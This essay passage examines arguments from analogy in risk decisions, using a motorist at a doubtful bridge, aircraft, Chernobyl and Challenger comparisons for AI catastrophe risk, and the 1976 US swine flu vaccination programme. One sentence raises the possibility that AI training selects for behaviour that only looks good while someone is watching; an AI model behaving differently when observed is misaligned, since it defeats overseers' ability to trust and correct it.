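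A closer likeness can make an argument from analogy weaker. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, so perhaps simple organisms could live on Mars. Mars was warmer 3.5 billion years ago, and so less like Antarctica than it is now. But cold makes life harder, so the analogy supports life on Mars then more strongly than life there now.

The philosopher Mary Hesse therefore asked how the likenesses are connected to the conclusion. She required that the two cases share observable features and that, in the familiar case, those features be causally related to whatever is being inferred. She also required that the new case not be known to lack any essential feature of the familiar one. For example, in 1934 a pharmacologist looking for drugs against spasms noticed that one compound made mice curl their tails into an S, which he had seen only with morphine. He guessed that the compound would also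 relieve pain, and it did. The guess was reasonable because a drug that acts on the body as morphine does could well produce both effects.

Hesse's conditions exclude some good arguments. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve ways in which lightning resembled the electricity in his laboratory, and predicted that pointed metal would attract lightning too, though he knew of no cause that linked the twelve similarities to this one. Bartha (2009), in *By Parallel Reasoning*, instead requires a clear connection in the familiar case between the similarities and the conclusion, and no known difference that would break that connection in the new case. Bartha (2020) accepts that no universal formula can separate good analogies from bad ones, so judging an analogy requires some knowledge of the subject.

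Even a good analogy may show only that an idea deserves investigation, which is all Franklin asked for ("Let the experiment be made"). It is harder to see how an analogy could raise a probability. Bayes' rule requires new evidence, and an analogy usually draws on facts the listener already knows. If the motorist knows that a similar bridge fell last year, reminding him of it gives him no new evidence. The reminder may show him that he set his prior carelessly. He should then correct the prior, but not also count the reminder as evidence.

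### What the bridge can show

A comparison can illustrate a rule for making decisions, or it can be evidence of how likely a hazard is. Feynman used other solid-fuel rockets as evidence when he estimated the shuttle's risk. Their motors worked much like the shuttle's boosters, so their failures helped show how likely the shuttle was to fail.

The bridge can't be evidence of this kind about a virus or about AI, because it shares no relevant cause with either. Telling the story of the motorist and adding that AI is just the same gives no reason to put the chance of catastrophe at 10% rather than one in a million.

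The bridge is still useful as an illustration, because a single counterexample refutes a general rule. If someone says that we should never act on a warning from a man who is often wrong, or that we should do nothing until the experts agree, the motorist's case shows that this is bad advice. A person who would take the detour but ignores another danger that he considers just as probable and serious has to explain the difference, though he may well have a good answer.

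Bartha's test helps identify which parts of the story matter. The unreliable informant and the divided engineers are the most memorable parts, but they don't explain why the motorist should act. Suppose the engineers had said one in a million and one in 100,000. They would still disagree tenfold, and the man at the petrol station would be no more reliable, but even a walk with a torch would be a waste of effort. A new hazard can therefore have an unreliable informant and divided experts without justifying any precaution.

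### Removing the bridge's advantages

The motorist's decision at the bridge is easy for several reasons, any of which may not hold for a new hazard. He can check the danger easily and conclusively, and he has a precaution that causes little inconvenience. He understands what would kill him, he bears both the inconvenience and the risk himself, and he can turn back safely.

Suppose the other bridge is closed, turning back costs 400, and the torch lights only the first quarter of the bridge, so he would see one gap in four. If the chance of a gap is 1%, he should look, and drive on if he sees no gap. If it is 10%, he should turn back without looking, because finding no gap in the first quarter would lower the chance only to 7.7%, well above his threshold of 4%. The engineers' figures now lead to different decisions even about whether to take the short walk to look. Safety tests on a new drug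 or an AI system are often like this torch, in that they can reveal a danger but a good result doesn't rule one out.

The case for the detour also depends on how small a burden it is. Proposals about AI range from reporting serious accidents to banning whole lines of research, and the detour is comparable only to the less burdensome ones.

The motorist also knows that the danger is a gap in this bridge, so he can be sure that another bridge would avoid it. If the man had said only that something terrible would happen on the road that night, a detour might not help. If the detour had a 1% chance of helping, the probability of disaster needed to justify it would rise from 0.05% to 5%, which is between the engineers' estimates. Researchers who worry about AI describe several ways it could go wrong, and a measure that prevents one may do nothing about the others.

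Suppose the vehicle is a lorry, and its owner, safe at home, decides by phone whether the driver should cross. Turning back would cost the owner 400, and he would lose 2,000 if the lorry went into the river. If he considers only himself, he will send the driver across unless the chance of a gap is above 20%. If he also counts the driver's life, valued at 10,000, the threshold should be about 3.3%. At a 10% chance, a self-interested owner would therefore send the driver across, though the driver would say no if asked. A company that develops a dangerous technology is in a similar position to the owner if it keeps most of the profit while other people bear most of the risk.

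The road home may also carry a chance of a fatal crash. If it does, the motorist should turn back only when the bridge is more dangerous than that road by at least four percentage points. If the chance of a fatal crash on the way home is 7%, he should drive on even if the higher estimate for the bridge is right. Opponents of restrictions on AI often argue that stopping has its own dangers, for instance that a country which stopped would leave the technology to less careful rivals, but this claim needs evidence, as any competing warning does.

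Some of the differences between the bridge and AI favour acting on the warning. The motorist risks one life, and if he dies, other drivers will learn that the bridge is down. A catastrophe that killed everybody would be far worse, and nobody would be left to learn from it. Someone who rejects the comparison because AI is different still has to say whether each difference strengthens or weakens the case for acting.

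### The aircraft, the reactor and the shuttle

Another popular comparison is with an aircraft whose engineers give it a 10% chance of crashing. Almost everyone would refuse to board, and rightly. On Price's figure for commercial aviation, an ordinary flight is about a million times safer, so a passenger who hears 10% can infer that something is badly wrong with this aircraft and that he would do better to take a later one.

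The answer changes if this is the last aircraft out of a town surrounded by fire, and anyone who stays has a 30% chance of dying. Boarding then makes sense, even though the chance of a crash is still 10%. Similarly, a patient may sensibly accept an operation that kills one person in ten if his disease kills half of untreated patients. The original story leaves out what happens to those who stay behind, because an ordinary traveller who doesn't board is usually only delayed. With AI, people disagree about what would happen if we held back.

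The aircraft analogy is misleading in two other ways. The aircraft's engineers can inspect a finished machine, while AI researchers who give a 10% estimate are mostly judging systems that nobody has built. A passenger can also refuse to board, but nobody could opt out of a catastrophe that killed everyone. Because people would have no such choice, the case for public control is stronger than the analogy suggests, even if the question about boarding is less apt.

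In one analogy for AI risk, a guard at the Chernobyl nuclear power station hears arguing in the control room on the night of the 1986 disaster and goes in. One technician tells him there is a 10% chance that the reactor will explode if they continue the test, others fear something different, and the man in charge says there is no danger. The dialogue is invented to match what AI researchers say about their own field. The guard knows no physics and has to decide whom to believe. The story encourages the listener to think he should throw out whoever is dismissing the risk.

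Knowing how that night ended makes the guard's decision look much easier than it would have been. Engineers must have argued in many control rooms on nights when nothing exploded, so the quarrel by itself is weak evidence of danger. The guard would also need to know what to do. The Chernobyl operators took the obvious precaution of pressing the emergency shutdown button seconds before the explosion. Pressing it at that moment helped to cause the disaster, because the control rods had graphite tips that at first increased the reaction as the rods went in.

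Price's comparison of AI with the space shuttle Challenger is more careful, because he discusses the differences himself. Challenger's engineers had designed the part they expected to fail, and one of them, Roger Boisjoly, had warned managers in writing six months before the launch. Many leading scientists worry about AI, but Price accepts that their link to the danger is less direct, since artificial general intelligence is "not launching tomorrow". NASA also had people whose job was to weigh the engineers' advice, although they did it badly. AI has no equivalent institution, and Price concludes that journals such as *Nature* must take on some of the responsibility for now. AI might also endanger eight billion people, rather than the seven aboard Challenger.

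The last difference Price lists strengthens his case for taking the warning seriously, but the others make the comparison weaker evidence that the warning is right. He also considers the objection that the engineers had objective probabilities and AI researchers do not. He replies that this is only a difference of degree, because NASA had run no large statistical trials and decision-makers often have to rely on rough expert judgement.

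That is true, but the difference in degree is large. The engineers had evidence from an earlier cold launch and from the record of other rockets. NASA could also have waited for a warmer day, and people who want to delay AI have to explain what the equivalent of a warmer day would be.

Price's other historical example is the *Titanic*, whose captain had warnings of icebergs and did not slow down. Both cases show how much harm can follow when people ignore a good warning. They can't show how often warnings like these are right, because Price chose only cases that ended in disaster. A fair sample would also include ships that received ice warnings, kept up their speed and arrived safely.

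### Comparisons chosen for the picture

Some people who follow the debate about AI think it relies far too heavily on comparisons. People have likened advanced AI to nuclear weapons, an engineered virus, a visiting alien species and a lion cub that grows up to maul its owner. The critics accept that a comparison can explain an idea or show that something is possible. They object when a speaker uses one to suggest that the outcome is likely, because the comparison can seem to rest on a detailed model of how AI will behave, and nobody has such a model.

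The critics' best example is a comparison between training an AI and raising a baby chimpanzee, which may be charming when young and still tear off your face as an adult. They ask why the comparison uses a chimpanzee rather than a golden retriever. People raise and try to teach both animals, and the speaker seems to have picked the one that suits the conclusion. Those who fear AI readily find fault with reassuring comparisons, such as the claim that AI is only a tool like a digital map, and the critics want them to judge their own comparisons as strictly.

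One reply is that the critics have no better method. The systems in question don't exist yet, so nobody can examine them, and there is no accepted theory of how they will work. A critic who predicts that future AI will be helpful because today's systems are may call this a straightforward extrapolation, but they are also reasoning from a familiar case to an unfamiliar one. Stating an analogy openly at least lets other people see the reasoning and criticize it.

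This is a fair reply to anyone who wants to abolish analogies, but it doesn't make the chimpanzee a better analogy than the dog. That choice depends on why adult dogs are usually safe and adult chimpanzees are not. Much of the difference exists because people have bred dogs for thousands of years and kept the ones that behaved well. The useful question about AI is then whether training selects for good behaviour in the same way, or only for behaviour that looks good while someone is watching. Researchers can study this directly, and once they do, neither analogy adds much to the argument.

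### The swine flu programme of 1976

In 1976 the United States government acted on a comparison with an earlier disaster. Neustadt and Fineberg reconstructed the decision in *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978), written for the next administration's health secretary. That January, recruits at Fort Dix, an army camp in New Jersey, fell ill, and one who had refused to go to hospital died after an overnight hike. The Center for Disease Control (CDC) found that he and three others had swine flu. Experts believed that a virus of this type had caused the 1918 pandemic, which killed about 20 million people worldwide, including half a million in the United States.

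By March, doctors had confirmed 13 cases, and blood tests suggested that as many as 500 recruits had caught the virus. Investigators found no person-to-person spread anywhere else in the world. When the CDC's advisory committee met on 10 March, most members privately put the chance of a pandemic between 2% and 20%. One prominent virologist, Edwin Kilbourne, thought it very likely. The members did not share their estimates with one another, and agreed only that a pandemic was possible.

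The warning became stronger as officials passed it up the government. David Sencer, the CDC's director, wrote of a "strong possibility" and mentioned the deaths in the 1918 flu pandemic. After meeting him, the health secretary, David Mathews, told the budget director that the virus "will kill one million Americans in 1976". President Ford heard that the probability was unknown. Theodore Cooper, the government's senior health official, refused to give him a number, although he once offered "one to 99".

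The comparison with 1918 led people to merge two questions, whether the virus would spread and how deadly it would be if it did. Neustadt and Fineberg suggest that some committee members may have had in mind a low probability both of a pandemic and of its being as deadly as 1918. If each probability were 2%, the combined chance would be 1 in 2,500, or 400 expected deaths if such a pandemic would kill a million Americans. Someone who put the chance of a pandemic at 20% and assumed it would be as deadly as 1918 would expect 200,000 deaths.

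Family memories made the 1918 pandemic more vivid. Cooper's father, a doctor, had told him terrible stories about it. When an official described the new virus at Mathews's staff meeting, the others began telling stories of their own. Mathews gave Ford a new history of the pandemic.

On 24 March Ford met a group of scientists and asked whether anyone objected to vaccinating the whole country. No one spoke up, though one of them later regretted his silence. Ford then announced that he would ask Congress for $135 million to make enough vaccine for every American.

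Vaccinations began on 1 October. Ten days later, three people over 70 died soon after receiving injections at a clinic in Pittsburgh, and nine states suspended their programmes. The CDC then correctly explained that 10 to 12 of every 100,000 people in their early seventies die on an ordinary day, so some were bound to die shortly after a vaccination. Officials had not prepared the public for such deaths.

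In November a doctor in Minnesota reported a patient with Guillain-Barré syndrome, a paralysis that is occasionally fatal. Further reports followed, and early figures suggested that vaccinated people were eleven times as likely as others to develop it. The risk was only about 1 in 105,000, with a risk of death of about 1 in 2 million. Those rates imply about 380 cases and 20 deaths among the roughly 40 million people vaccinated. The government stopped the programme on 16 December. The pandemic never came, and investigators found only one case outside Fort Dix that autumn that they could not trace directly to pigs.

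Neustadt and the historian Ernest May later recommended a simple precaution against misleading precedents in their book *Thinking in Time*. Before relying on a past case, officials should write down how the present one resembles it and how it differs. Using what the CDC knew in March 1976, the list might have looked like this:

| Like 1918 | Unlike 1918 |
|---|---|
| The virus was of a related type | A virus of this type had been mild when last common, in the 1920s |
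| It could pass from person to person | It had done so in one army camp and apparently nowhere else |
| People under 50 had no specific antibodies to it | Manufacturers could make a vaccine before the next winter |
| It had killed a healthy young man | He had gone on an overnight hike while ill, and perhaps 500 others had caught the virus and lived |
| Bacterial pneumonia could follow the flu | Doctors had antibiotics to treat it |

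The list would have shown officials what they still needed to find out, and that 1918 was not the only precedent. The pandemics of 1957 and 1968 had also followed the appearance of new strains, and they were much less deadly. But the list doesn't show that the danger was imaginary. No laboratory test could reveal how deadly the virus would be, and deadliness was the most important point of comparison with 1918.

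### Whether the decision was wrong or only unlucky

The absence of a pandemic doesn't prove that Ford was wrong. Even at the committee's highest common estimate, 20%, there was an 80% chance that none would come. Whether his decision was sound depends on what his advisers knew and what other precautions he could have taken.

One committee member, Russell Alexander, had raised such an alternative: he wanted the government to make the vaccine, but asked what evidence would lead it to store the doses instead of using them. Nobody answered him. Sencer's staff had already dismissed storage because a vaccine takes two weeks to produce immunity, and air travellers could spread the virus across the country in that time. Officials also feared what people would say if a pandemic struck while the vaccine was in storage. Some sceptics in the states later said they could have planned and carried out vaccinations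 within two months of a second outbreak.

Another member, Reuel Stallones, explained the committee's logic to Neustadt and Fineberg with a table of four possibilities. In the table, public health suffered avoidable harm only if a pandemic came and there was no programme. A programme without a pandemic counted as no loss. In terms of the bridge analogy, Stallones assumed that precaution had no downside, which left out side effects and the public's loss of trust in the CDC.

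A rough calculation can compare using the vaccine with storing it. Suppose that vaccinating everyone before winter would prevent 70% of the deaths in a pandemic, and that waiting for a second outbreak would prevent 40% (both percentages are invented). The 1957 pandemic killed more than 60,000 Americans. If a new one would kill 60,000 without a vaccine, vaccinating early would save, on average, 360 more lives than waiting at a 2% chance of a pandemic, and 3,600 more at a 20% chance. On the information available in March, a plan to vaccinate everyone was therefore reasonable.

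By October the virus had still not reappeared. If a coming pandemic had one chance in ten of going undetected that long, estimates of 2% and 20% should have fallen to about 0.2% and 2.4%. The extra lives saved by vaccinating early would then fall to about 37 and 440. If all 213 million people had received the vaccine, a fatal side effect in one person in 2 million would have killed about 107. At the lower estimate, that is more people than early vaccination would have saved, though at the higher estimate it would still have been worthwhile. But if a pandemic would have killed a million people, as Mathews assumed, vaccinating early would have saved about 610 extra lives even at the lower estimate. At that estimate, whether early vaccination was worthwhile depends on how literally one takes the comparison with 1918.

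Officials could not have made this calculation in October because they did not yet know about the side effect. A trial of 5,000 people would have had less than a 5% chance of producing a single case. Officials were unlucky in that respect, though this sort of risk was why Alexander had argued for caution about putting foreign material into 200 million bodies.

The officials' real mistake was to decide in March whether to vaccinate people, when they could have waited until the autumn. Manufacturers did have to order eggs for the vaccine within about two weeks, but Sencer's memorandum gave both decisions the same deadline. The government then had no agreed point at which a summer without outbreaks would change its plans. Neustadt and Fineberg accept that starting to make vaccine at the first hint of a killer virus can be sensible, but consider all-out action without clearer evidence "a mistake".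 They recommend that officials answer Alexander's question before committing themselves: what evidence would make them change course, and to what?

People now cite swine flu as a warning against overreaction, and that comparison needs the same scrutiny as the one with 1918. Storing the vaccine was a good option because doctors would probably have seen the first outbreaks of a flu pandemic in time to protect most people. Neustadt and Fineberg admit that even this meant waiting for some people to die. Preparing and then waiting may not work for a hazard that might give no smaller warning before a catastrophe.
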